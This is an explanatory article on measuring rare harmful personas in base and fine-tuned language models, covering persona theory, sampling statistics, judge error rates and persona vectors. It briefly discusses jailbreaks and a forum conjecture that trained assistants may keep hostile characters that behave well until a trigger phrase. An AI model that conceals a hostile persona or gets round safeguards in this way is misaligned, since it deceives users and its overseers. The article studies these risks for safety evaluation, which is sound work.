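# Measuring rare harmful personas and values in base and fine-tuned language models

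## Base models, personas and rare events

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. After training on a very large collection of documents, it can continue a recipe, a physics lecture or a threatening letter, usually in the manner of someone who writes that kind of text. Researchers call such a simulated speaker a persona, meaning a set of traits, values and style that stays consistent across what the speaker says. Most of the personas a model can produce are harmless, but a few are malicious or hold values that its developers would reject. These can be so rare in ordinary use that a reader could read thousands of outputs without finding one. Estimating how rare they are, before and after developers turn the model into an assistant, takes some machine learning and a lot of statistics.

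### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far (the context), the model computes a probability for every possible next token. To produce a passage, a program draws one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. The same prompt can therefore lead to different passages.

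A setting called temperature changes the probabilities from which the program samples each token. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a lower one shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones. If the only two possible tokens have probabilities 0.999 and 0.001, a temperature of 0.5 lowers the second token's probability from one in a thousand to about one in a million. Anyone who reports the probability of a rare output therefore has to report the temperature too.

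Developers first train a model only to predict the next token of existing documents. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Post-training, which includes supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues and reinforcement learning, then turns the base model into an assistant. But Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that a base model already works as a crude assistant if someone formats the prompt as a dialogue. They cite earlier work that did this with a prompt of fourteen sample conversations in which the assistant is helpful.

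Each layer of a language model turns its input into long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a direction in the space of those numbers. Researchers add it to the activations while the model runs to make a trait more or less likely, without changing the trained parameters. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* places steering between prompting and further training in both effort and effect. The researcher has to choose a layer, a direction and a coefficient that sets the strength. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used layer 16 or 20 of the openly released base model OLMo-3 7B, with a coefficient that kept the text coherent. Across 17 checkpoints from that model's pretraining, the persona directions emerged early and then stayed stable. They included a direction for an evil persona, which, at least in this model, was present long before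 any assistant training.

### From many authors to many speakers

A corpus of web text constantly contradicts itself, but a single document is mostly consistent because one person wrote it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) builds on this regularity by defining a persona as whatever persists across one speaker's documents. The speaker may write formally at work and casually to friends, but the way they respond to a given situation stays the same. Anything that persists helps a model predict text. For example, a model that detects that the first paragraph of a letter comes from a bitter former employee will predict the second paragraph better than one that has learned only average English.

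The best-known version of this idea is in *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous writer janus (2022). The essay separates the simulator, which is the trained model treated as a rule for extending text, from the simulacra, which are the characters and scenes that appear when the rule is applied repeatedly. It compares the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern a student taking an exam, though a wrong answer is not evidence of a flaw in those laws. From this, janus derives the "prediction orthogonality thesis", which holds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals, within the limits of its ability. A model's skill at prediction is therefore no evidence about the values of the characters it simulates. On this view, asking whether a base model "has" bad values means asking how often, and in which contexts, it produces a character who has them.

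A few months later Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested the idea in a toy world. An imaginary encyclopedia has equal numbers of three kinds of author. One believes a set of propositions A, another believes a different set B, and the last believes everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, with no label for the author, and trained a small network to predict them. Of the articles the network then produced, 31% fitted an A author, 33% fitted a B author, and the remaining 36% fitted only an author who believed everything. A linear classifier could identify the author's type from the network's activations at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the activations to their average over A articles, the network produced A propositions 89% of the time, so the information about the author influenced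 the output.

Real text is messier, and Andreas concedes that real models do not infer authors so cleanly. The closest natural example he discusses is a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. One neuron predicted whether a review was favourable with 92% accuracy, and fixing its value high or low controlled the sentiment of newly generated reviews. Sentiment is much less than a full persona, but the network learned to represent this fact about the writer without labels, because doing so helped it predict words.

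Andreas also describes how a speaker arises during sampling. The model starts with no commitment to any set of beliefs, and each new token adds evidence about who is writing. If the model happens to sample the claim that rutabagas are sentient, which few authors believe, then to predict well it has to follow the other beliefs that such an author would hold. One improbable token early in a passage can therefore lead to a rare persona for the rest of it.

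Pretraining penalises a model for dropping such speakers altogether. The loss on each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so assigning zero probability to something in the corpus would make the loss infinite. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe minimising this loss as minimising the model's KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) from the human text it learns from. They therefore expect a base model to cover the whole range of plausible human speakers. However, pretraining puts very little pressure on the model to get the frequencies of rare speakers right, so a rare speaker's share of the corpus is a poor guide to the share the model gives it. If one document in a million comes from a certain kind of author, and the model behaves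 as if the figure were one in ten million, the average loss per document rises by only about a millionth of a unit.

### Post-training as evidence about a character

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, claim no originality for the ingredients of their theory, the persona selection model. Their contribution was to name it and apply it to assistants. According to the theory, a language model learns a distribution over personas during pretraining, drawn from real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems. This distribution includes competing hypotheses about the character who speaks in the assistant's turn of a dialogue, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example then serves as evidence, shifting weight towards hypotheses that predict the approved reply and away from those that don't. The result is the Assistant persona, the default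 character that a post-trained model plays. Strictly, this persona is still a distribution over versions of that character, and the context of a conversation can shift it further.

As an invented example of what the theory implies for rare personas, suppose a helpful character would give the approved reply with probability 0.9 and a rude one with probability 0.3. By Bayes' rule, each training example with the approved reply cuts the odds of the rude character against the helpful one to a third. Ten examples cut them by a factor of about 59,000, though the odds never reach zero. If none of the examples offers an occasion for malice, a malicious character would give the approved reply as often as the helpful one, and its odds against the helpful one would stay the same. This example only illustrates the theory, because real training adjusts parameters in small steps and need not follow Bayes'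 rule.

Researchers dispute how accurate the persona picture is. Marks and colleagues leave open whether post-training also creates goals that belong to no persona, and one of their own findings, from a coin-flip experiment, fits badly with the view that a post-trained model is still purely a predictor of text. *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's plain-language summary, adds that longer and more intensive post-training might make future models less persona-like. Some critics object to treating a model as a mixture at all. As a model of behaviour, the persona picture is useful to the extent that its predictions are correct.

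### The mixture and its tail

Let c stand for the context, x for the text that follows, and z for a persona. If the output is a blend of personas, then

$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_z p(z \mid c)\, p(x \mid z, c)$$

The left side is the probability that the model continues the context c with the text x. On the right, the mixture weight p(z | c) is the probability that the model gives to persona z in that context, and p(x | z, c) is the probability that this persona would produce x. Multiplying the two for each persona and adding the products gives the total probability of x.

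Kang and colleagues write the same equation with an integral in place of the sum, and they use z more broadly, to include passing emotions and goals as well as lasting traits. z is unobserved because the training data do not record it, and a short description in the prompt does not fully determine it. Kang and colleagues note that a few demographic traits describe a whole population, so two runs from the same prompt may correctly produce two people who disagree with each other.

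The table gives invented weights for four personas in two contexts, and the chance that each persona's reply urges someone to do harm.

| Persona | Weight after a plain question | Weight in a thriller villain's scene | Chance of a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient expert | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Casual forum poster | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Sarcastic troll | 0.0499 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Malicious adviser | 0.0001 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

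The tail of a distribution is its improbable end. After a plain question, the malicious adviser is far out in the tail, with a weight of one in 10,000. Under the formula, the chance of a harmful reply is also about one in 10,000, but the adviser accounts for only half of that (0.0001 × 0.5). The other half comes from the troll, who almost never urges harm but appears about 500 times as often. The number of harmful replies is therefore not enough to work out how often malicious personas appear.

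In the villain's scene, the adviser is the most likely speaker, and the chance of a harmful reply is about 0.30. If one context in a thousand is a scene like this and the rest are plain questions, the adviser's average weight is about seven in 10,000, and six sevenths of that comes from the villain scenes. The average describes neither kind of context well. A tail probability, the small probability of an event such as a harmful persona appearing, is therefore meaningful only for a stated model, prompt distribution and decoding setting.

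It is less clear how much context still matters after post-training. Kang and colleagues argue that instruction tuning makes the personality part of z largely independent of c, so the assistant keeps the same voice across conversations. But this can only be a tendency. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) scores each response from 0 to 1 for how strongly it expresses a persona, and notes that the expected score can be low under the default Assistant prompt but high under a prompt that explicitly asks for the persona. The persona selection model also attributes some jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, to context with so many compliant examples that it overwhelms the evidence from training.

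### Small probabilities at scale

The expected number of events is the number of responses multiplied by the probability of the event in each. The United Nations University article *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025. If each message drew one response, an event with probability one in a million would occur about 2,500 times a day, or between one and two times a minute. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues estimate in *How People Use ChatGPT* that around 10% of the world's adults were using the service in July 2025. A year later OpenAI reported more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

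The multiplication gives a reliable estimate only if the probability is an average over the prompts that people really send. A probability measured on a developer's test prompts may be too low if the tests contain nothing like the villain's scene, or too high if they contain little else. A thousand events could come from a thousand unconnected users or from a few dozen long conversations of one unusual kind. Before release, a developer who samples 10,000 responses has only about a 1% chance of seeing even one event whose probability is one in a million.

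## Defining the event and counting it by direct sampling

The most direct way to find out how often a model does something harmful is to run it many times and count. This approach, called naive sampling, requires a definition of the event but no theory of how the model works. People may mean any of three things by "the probability of harmful behaviour".

### Three quantities

Suppose someone sends one fixed prompt c to a model again and again. A judge, meaning the classifier or model that decides whether an output counts as the event, gives each output x a verdict h(x; c), which is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for any other. The elicitation probability is the chance of a 1:

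$$Q(c) = \Pr_{x \sim p(\cdot \mid c)}\,[\,h(x; c) = 1\,]$$

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calls this the query risk. The prompt is fixed, so all the randomness comes from token sampling.

The share of prompts that lead to harm is a separate quantity. Under greedy decoding, where the program always picks the most likely token, each prompt has a single output, so Q(c) is either 0 or 1 and only the choice of prompt is random. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a post on work at the Alignment Research Center, uses this setting to estimate how likely a prompt drawn from a stated distribution is to make the model produce one particular token. At ordinary temperatures, measuring the share requires a cut-off for which prompts count, such as at least one harmful reply in 10,000 tries.

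Suppose two hypothetical models are tested on the same 1,000 prompts. Model A has a one-in-a-thousand chance of replying harmfully to each prompt, while model B always replies harmfully to one prompt and never to the others. Both have an average harm rate of one in a thousand. A test with greedy decoding would probably find no harmful replies from model A and one from model B. With 10,000 sampled replies per prompt, almost all the prompts would produce harm at least once from model A, but still only one would from model B.

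The mixture weight p(z | c) describes the speaker rather than the output. Q(c) is a total over all the personas, so measuring it gives only one equation, while each persona has two unknowns: its weight and its chance of giving a harmful reply. If Q(c) is one in 10,000, a hostile persona might have a weight of one in 10,000 and do harm in every reply, or a weight of one in 100 and do harm in one reply out of 100. More samples make the estimate of Q(c) more precise but don't show which is true.

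In the extreme case, a hostile persona replies to this prompt exactly as a helpful one would. Its weight could then be almost anything, because moving weight between the two changes no output probability. Cleo Nardo, who wrote the 2023 forum post *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, conjectures in the discussion below it that only hostile characters of this kind remain in trained assistants. Training would have eliminated any that misbehave half the time, and the rest would behave well until a particular phrase triggered them. The statistical problem exists whether or not this speculation is right.

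It is also easy to make the opposite mistake and count a harmless persona as harmful, since a harmless novelist can write a villain's lines. Longer outputs help a little because a persona is consistent by definition. A malicious adviser will probably follow one harmful remark with another, while a helpful speaker who slipped once probably won't. But the novelist's villain also stays in character, so longer outputs don't help there. Anyone who reports a weight for a hostile persona therefore has to say which behaviour they took as a sign of it, and the number is at best the weight of speakers who show that sign in that context.

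### What an estimate depends on

Even Q(c), the simplest of these quantities, changes with the wording of the prompt. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, and found that a paraphrase could shift the estimated probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. They also tested 100 of the requests by direct sampling, with 100 tries per wording. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests in their original wording, and to 61% when they used the worst paraphrase of each. An estimate from a single wording is therefore a poor predictor of what happens when many users ask for the same thing in their own words.

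The decoding setting matters just as much. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) compared greedy decoding with repeated sampling. One test used a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The model seemed to have forgotten the material under greedy decoding, but repeated sampling produced correct answers. For 38% of the questions, the upper confidence bound on the probability of leaking the supposedly forgotten information was above 10%.

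Scholten and colleagues sampled answers to 100 harmful requests from three chat or base models, with 1,024 answers in the examples they plot. For all three models, the average toxicity of the samples was well above that of the greedy answer. They also showed two unlearning methods with identical greedy scores but very different spreads of sampled answers. A greedy test is equivalent to sampling at a temperature of zero, a setting most users never encounter. Repeated sampling is closer to real use, though this study measured answers only to fixed prompts.

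Output length can change whether a reply is judged harmful. A short limit may cut a reply off before it turns harmful, or before it becomes clear that a harmful-looking reply contains nothing usable. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) give an example of the second problem in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. An earlier paper had printed the beginning of a GPT-4 answer that seemed to contain dangerous instructions, but when they tried to reproduce the result, the full answers contained nothing anyone could act on. In *LMTailRisk*, the code that Angell and colleagues released, the example command for harmful requests limits each answer to 150 tokens, while the one for persona traits allows 1,000. Their paper gives no limit for its main sampling experiment.

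Finally, the judge is part of the definition of the event. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) had a second judge rescore the same 12 million outputs, which a small Qwen model had generated from altered versions of 400 prompts. Two prompts had no harmful output according to the second judge, and 23 had none when both judges had to agree that an output was harmful.

### How far counting can reach

Suppose that the event has probability p and that a researcher draws n independent outputs. The number of events X follows a binomial distribution with mean np and variance np(1 − p). The natural estimate of p is X/n, whose standard deviation is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. Dividing by p gives the relative standard error:

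$$\frac{\mathrm{SE}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

For a rare event, the relative error of the estimate depends almost entirely on the expected number of events. It is about 32% for ten events and 10% for a hundred. If the event's probability p is one in 100,000, a million samples yield about ten events, and reducing the error to 10% takes ten million samples.

When there are few events, the confidence interval extends further above the estimate than below it. For ten events in 10,000 samples, the estimate is 0.001 and the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. (Angell and colleagues give this interval in a footnote but print the upper end as 0.00018, which must be a typo because it is below the lower end.) For one event in 10,000 samples, the interval runs from about 0.0000025 to 0.00056, so the upper end is more than 200 times the lower end.

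Finding no events still puts an upper bound on p. The chance of zero events in n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any larger p would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time. Clopper and Pearson published the general form of this bound, which works for any number of events, in 1934, and Scholten and colleagues use it.

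| Samples | 95% upper bound after zero events | Value of p that gives about ten events | Chance of at least one event if p is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | over 99.99% |

Choosing a yes-or-no event before sampling allows a tighter bound when the event is rare. Scholten and colleagues also give a bound for graded scores that holds at every threshold at once, but it adds a margin of √(ln(1/α)/(2n)), where n is the number of samples and 1 − α is the confidence level. With 1,024 samples and 95% confidence, that margin is 3.8 percentage points even if no output scores above the threshold. The bound for a single yes-or-no event that never occurs in those samples would be about 0.3%.

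These formulas assume independent draws. Repeated answers to one prompt meet this assumption when estimating that prompt's rate, as do single answers to many randomly chosen prompts when estimating the average over prompts. Taking many answers to each of a few prompts violates it when estimating that average. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 always produces harm and the rest never do, so the average rate is one in 1,000. A tester who takes 100 answers to each of 100 random prompts has a 90% chance of missing every harmful prompt. The tester would then see no events in 10,000 samples and wrongly conclude that the average is below three in 10,000.

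Counting on this scale is possible for small models. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri drew 100,000 answers from Qwen 3 4B for each of 200 harmful requests, or 20 million in all, as a reference for testing a method that needs fewer answers. They checked which of the requests with no compliant answer in the first hundred had at least one in the full 100,000. Even when a request had none in 100,000, they could conclude only that the probability of compliance was likely below three in 100,000.

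### When most flags are false

So far the arithmetic has treated the judge's verdict as the truth. Let θ be the true rate of harmful outputs, q₁ the judge's sensitivity (the share of harmful outputs that it flags) and f its false-positive rate (the share of harmless outputs that it flags). *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the relation between these and the share of all outputs that the judge flags, in slightly different notation:

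$$p_{\text{flag}} = q_1\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

Suppose one output in 100,000 is harmful, and the judge catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000. In a million outputs, the judge flags nine of the ten harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. More than 99% of the flags are therefore false, and the flagged rate is about 100 times the true rate.

False alarms can distort the estimate of a rare event more than missed events, which can at worst reduce it to zero. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that the false-positive rate f contributes a term f/θ to the relative error, which grows without limit as the event gets rarer. With θ and f both at one in 1,000 and 90% sensitivity, the measured rate is 90% too high. For common events, the measured rate can instead be too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge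 Evaluations* (2025) uses an example judge that wrongly accepts 30% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones. By the formula above, this judge overstates true rates below 75% and understates those above it.

The textbook remedy is to solve the equation for θ:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p_{\text{flag}} - \hat f}{\hat q_1 - \hat f}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains how to estimate q₁ and f from a calibration set with trusted labels. With the exact rates of the example, the formula correctly returns one in 100,000. But it subtracts 1,000 expected false flags from 1,009 expected flags, and that difference of nine is smaller than the chance variation in the number of flags, which is about 32 in either direction for a million outputs. Overestimating the false-positive rate f by just 1% would also make the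 corrected rate negative. Measuring f to within 1% would take about ten million labelled harmless outputs.

Published calibration sets are thousands of times smaller. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public test set for attacks on safeguards, compared judges on 300 examples. A widely used classifier from the HarmBench test set had a false-positive rate of 26.8%. A third of the examples were harmless texts that resembled harmful ones, so the rate on plain refusals should be much lower. However, 300 examples are too few to show whether it is one in 1,000 or one in 100,000. The result also casts some doubt on the exact toxicity figures of Scholten and colleagues, who used the same classifier.

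Re-judging the flagged outputs is much more practical. In the example, a reader has to check about 1,009 outputs instead of a million. A perfect reader would keep the nine real ones, giving an estimate of 0.9 in 100,000, which is close to the true rate. A second automated judge with the same error rates would leave about eight real events and one false one, if its errors were independent of the first judge's.

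That condition often fails. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with human labels on outputs from attacks and direct requests. For some kinds of request, the judges were nearly unanimous and still wrong. A judge's accuracy dropped sharply on outputs that the other three had all misjudged, in one case from 54% to 17%. People also make mistakes. The three experts who labelled answers for *JailbreakBench* agreed about 95% of the time. If a human reader wrongly confirmed even 5% of the thousand false flags, 50 of them would remain alongside nine real events. Several people would have to read each flagged output and settle their disagreements.

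Re-judging also can't recover events that the judge never flagged. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) tested small judges, with seven to nine billion parameters, that often labelled harmful answers as merely evasive. One such judge agreed with a frontier model on nearly four fifths of the items, but this mistake still reduced the measured rate of harmful answers by a factor of more than twenty. In the example, such a judge would most likely flag none of the ten harmful outputs. Reading a random sample of the unflagged outputs would not help, because with ten harmful outputs in a million, a person would have to read about 100,000 on average to find one. The judge's sensitivity therefore has to be measured on harmful outputs obtained in some other way, which may be easier or harder for the judge to recognise.

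### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell and colleagues ran the largest published test of this kind on several models. They used the 313 harmful requests that Souly and colleagues compiled for StrongREJECT, and did not try to bypass the models' safeguards. They sampled 10,000 answers to each request from each of five safety-tuned, open-weight models at temperature 1.0, or about 3.1 million answers per model. An automated judge scored each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and Angell and colleagues counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful. For comparison, they also generated one greedy answer to each request.

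The last column of the table is an added calculation. It gives the false-positive rate that would produce the result in the third column if every answer were harmless and the judge erred equally often on every request.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 | False-positive rate that would explain the third column |
|---|---|---|---|
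| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 1 in 1,900 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 1 in 7,400 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 1 in 9,800 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 1 in 32,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 1 in 51,000 |

The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer, and the share of answers that were harmful could be far smaller. The figure also depends on the number of tries, since any request with a nonzero chance of a harmful answer will eventually produce one. The rise from 1.6% in the greedy column reflects a change in decoding as well as more tries. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, but repetition had reversed this ranking by 1,000 samples per request.

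A judge with a very low error rate could produce numbers like these. If it wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers, the chance of at least one false flag in 10,000 such answers is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. A model that never gave a harmful answer would then appear to fail on about 63% of the requests, almost exactly the figure for Qwen2.5-7B.

The judge's validation can't rule this out. Angell and colleagues used the smaller of the two StrongREJECT judges. Souly and colleagues made it by fine-tuning the two-billion-parameter model Gemma 2B on scores from a larger model, then compared it with human ratings of 1,361 answers. It ranked methods of attack in nearly the same order as people did, and its average score was only 0.035 on answers that people considered completely harmless. But that average is compatible with any false-positive rate from zero to nearly 5% at a threshold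 of 0.75. Even if the judge had made no false flags on 1,361 harmless answers, the 3/n rule would only have put the rate below about one in 450.

The results for Olmo-3-7B suggest that most of Llama-3.1-8B's apparent failures are real, if the judge has the same false-positive rate on every request and every model. Since 17.9% of Olmo's requests had a flag, that rate could hardly be much above one in 51,000. At that rate, false flags would account for only about 18 of the 74 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B.

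However, false-positive rates vary. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that the accuracy of the same judge depended on which model had written the answer. *Escaping Alignment* found that almost all flags on its 20 hardest prompts were false, and that the false-positive rate on those prompts was about 1.4%. At that rate, 10,000 harmless answers to one request would produce about 140 flags, so a request with many flags might have no harmful answers.

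Angell and colleagues report no human check of the flagged answers, and they acknowledge in their limitations section that judge errors could affect the estimates. They print one flagged answer from Llama-3.1-8B, which gives a disclaimer and then begins to help with a request about forged identity documents, so at least some of the flags look correct. Their importance-sampling estimates, which come from a model altered to misbehave more often, mostly agree with the direct counts. But the same judge scored both sets of answers, so this agreement supports the sampling method without testing the judge's accuracy.

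The closest thing to a human check is in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, where people labelled 6,642 outputs that the same small StrongREJECT judge had scored above 0.5 (equivalent to 0.75 or more on a five-value scale). They rated 1,437 of the outputs harmful and 5,205 harmless, so 78% of the flags were false. (The paper prints the two percentages the other way round, but it also notes that the number of outputs falls as the harm rating rises, which fits the counts.) Most of these outputs came from attacks, some of which produce garbled text or search for outputs that the judge will score as harmful, so the share of false flags may be quite different for the plain requests that Angell and colleagues used.

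*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first. If each flag independently had a 22% chance of being real, it would take about 13 flags on a request to be 95% sure that at least one was real. When a request has only one flag in 10,000 answers, someone has to read the flagged answer to find out whether the request should be counted.

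## What base models show when asked for personas and values

A base model does not reliably answer questions. If the prompt is only "Do you ever lie to people?", the model may continue with more questions, because the line looks like part of a questionnaire. To study personas and values, researchers therefore write the beginning of a document in which the answer would come next. That beginning is also evidence about who is speaking, so every format makes some speakers more likely than others.

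### Ways to question a base model

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* compares three prompt formats for bringing out an evil character called Alex. A description prompt is a paragraph about how Alex enjoys making people suffer, followed by the start of a sentence about something like what he would do with a neighbour's lost wallet. A dialogue prompt gives sample conversations and stops just before Alex's next turn. A narration prompt gives a few short stories, followed by a neutral opening for the model to continue. In each format, the researchers generated pairs of texts, one meant to be evil and one harmless, and a judge model scored them from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The pass rate was 72% for description pairs, 28% for narration pairs and 14% for dialogue pairs.

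These percentages measure how well the model responds to cues in the prompt. All three prompts make it fairly clear that Alex is evil, so the results don't show how often he would be evil without those cues. The narration examples add another bias, because the base model was partly imitating villains written by another language model. Frontier models routinely refused to write evil stories, so the researchers drafted the examples with a Llama model modified not to refuse, then rewrote them by hand.

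An unfinished first-person statement reveals less about what is being tested. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had two base models complete openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", with 400 completions for each experimental setting. Another model summarised the completions and sorted them under eight to ten labels. Self-presentation probably biases the results, because people write such sentences in profiles and job applications, where con artists seldom describe themselves as con artists. Kang and colleagues raise a related problem with questions about the future, since people often don't do what they say they will. They recommend asking a simulated person what they have just done.

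With a few worked examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting), a base model can also answer forced-choice questions. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, gave models four balanced examples, a short statement about a person, and a situation with two possible answers, A and B. They computed the log odds, log p(A) − log p(B), rather than sampling an answer. They did this for two prompts that differed in only one attribute of the person, such as tolerance for risk, and took the difference. A constant bias toward the letter A adds the same amount to both log odds, so it cancels.

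The measured effects of post-training depend on wording. Zhou and colleagues studied how post-training strengthens or weakens the effect of each of 57 attributes. In all six pairs of models they tested for this, a pattern learned under one wording predicted the effects under another wording worse than a pattern fitted to the new wording. Changing only the examples often worsened the predictions less.

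Multiple-choice surveys extend the same method to more options. The researcher reads the probability of each answer letter directly from the model, so even a probability of one in a million has no sampling error. But the order of the options also affects these probabilities. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) cites work by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues in which reordering the options alone pushed the answers towards a uniform distribution. If a base model gives the most extreme of five options a 20% probability, it may be picking a letter at random.

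*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) averages out such habits. Each item pairs one of ten harmless tasks with one of ten harmful tasks and assigns each task to a side of a coin. Every pair appears in four versions, which swap the sides of the coin and the order of the tasks, for a total of 400 items. If a model always gives heads a probability of 0.7, the harmless task leads by 0.4 when it is heads and trails by 0.4 when it is tails, so the average is zero. Across 13 pairs of base and post-trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the post-trained models favoured the harmless task and the base models had no such preference.

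However, the average could be zero because the base model's choices don't depend on what the tasks are, or because it imitates a mix of speakers, some who prefer the harmless task and others who prefer the harmful one.

Base models also often give answers that are not among the options. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) drew 200 responses to each of its short scenarios. Base models gave far more invalid responses than post-trained ones, and their valid responses were less stable. The paper therefore cautions against reading too much into its base-model results. Token probabilities can hide this problem. If a model gives A a probability of 2% and B 1%, rescaling them to sum to 100% gives 67% and 33%, but those figures describe only 3% of what the model would write.

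### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

A persona vector is a steering vector for a trait. Chen and colleagues developed the method in 2025 for post-trained models, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* adapts it to base models. The researchers use five pairs of character descriptions and 20 situations, which makes 100 texts per persona, and keep those that pass the judge. They average the activations over the generated tokens at one layer and subtract:

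$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{evil}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Here each term on the right is the mean activation for one kind of text.

This calculation discards all information about how often the model would write evil text. The researchers decide how many evil and harmless texts to generate, and each mean is the same whether the model would write such a text once in ten tries or once in a billion. A persona vector shows that the model distinguishes evil text from harmless text, but it doesn't give the evil persona's mixture weight.

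OLMo-3 7B had working persona vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining. It may have had them earlier, but the method can't detect them until the model can write coherent text. The effect of the evil vector levelled off by about 12 billion tokens of training, while a humour vector had barely emerged by the end of training. In Apertus-8B, a second open model, the vectors were already present in the earliest available checkpoint, after 1.4% of pretraining.

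The choice of format also changes which kind of evil the vector captures. The evil vectors from descriptions, dialogues and stories all had cosine similarities below 0.5 with one another, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Even so, each vector made the model more evil in at least two of the three formats. Most of the characters did harm as a means to an end, but the dialogue vector produced more who did harm for an ideal and very few who enjoyed it. A detector built from one of these vectors could therefore miss hostile speakers that another would find.

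Lu and colleagues mapped a much wider range of characters by telling three post-trained models to play 275 roles, including consultants, gamers, ghosts and hive minds. For each role, a model answered 240 questions under each of five sets of instructions, giving 1,200 answers. They averaged the model's activations for each role and found the directions along which the roles differed most. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation, depending on the model. The strongest direction was similar in all three models, with roles such as reviewer and consultant at one end and bard and ghost at the other. They then defined the Assistant Axis as the mean activation of the default Assistant minus the mean over the roles that the model had fully adopted.

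To test whether a base model has the same structure, researchers ran the base version of Gemma 2 27B on answers written by the post-trained version and found nearly identical directions. The base model evidently distinguishes the roles when it reads these answers, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would produce the roles by itself.

Lu and colleagues also added the axis, taken from the post-trained models, to the activations of two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. Pushing the models towards the Assistant end made their completions of "My job is to" more about supportive professions, such as therapy and consulting, and less about religious purposes. Their self-descriptions became friendlier and kinder. The researchers conclude that the Assistant mostly inherits from helpful human characters that the base model already represents, and that post-training later adds associations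 such as being an AI.

Like the persona vectors, the map does not show how rare a role would normally be, because every role gets 1,200 answers. Distance from the Assistant also does not measure malice. In tests of post-trained models, the angel and demon roles were similarly far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

### Base models as samples of human speakers

Kang and colleagues let the simulated speakers vary freely and compared them with real people. They took conversations from five collections, including Reddit threads, chats with AI systems and travel planning, and stopped each one before a human turn. Seven base models and their post-trained versions then wrote eight continuations for each conversation. The researchers instructed the post-trained models to simulate the user.

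Base models predicted human replies about as well as their own, while post-trained models predicted their own replies very well and human replies much less well. In the travel-planning task, where the simulated user has a private list of wishes, post-trained models averaged between 2.8 and 6.6 wishes per message, compared with 0.9 to 1.2 for base models and 0.9 for people.

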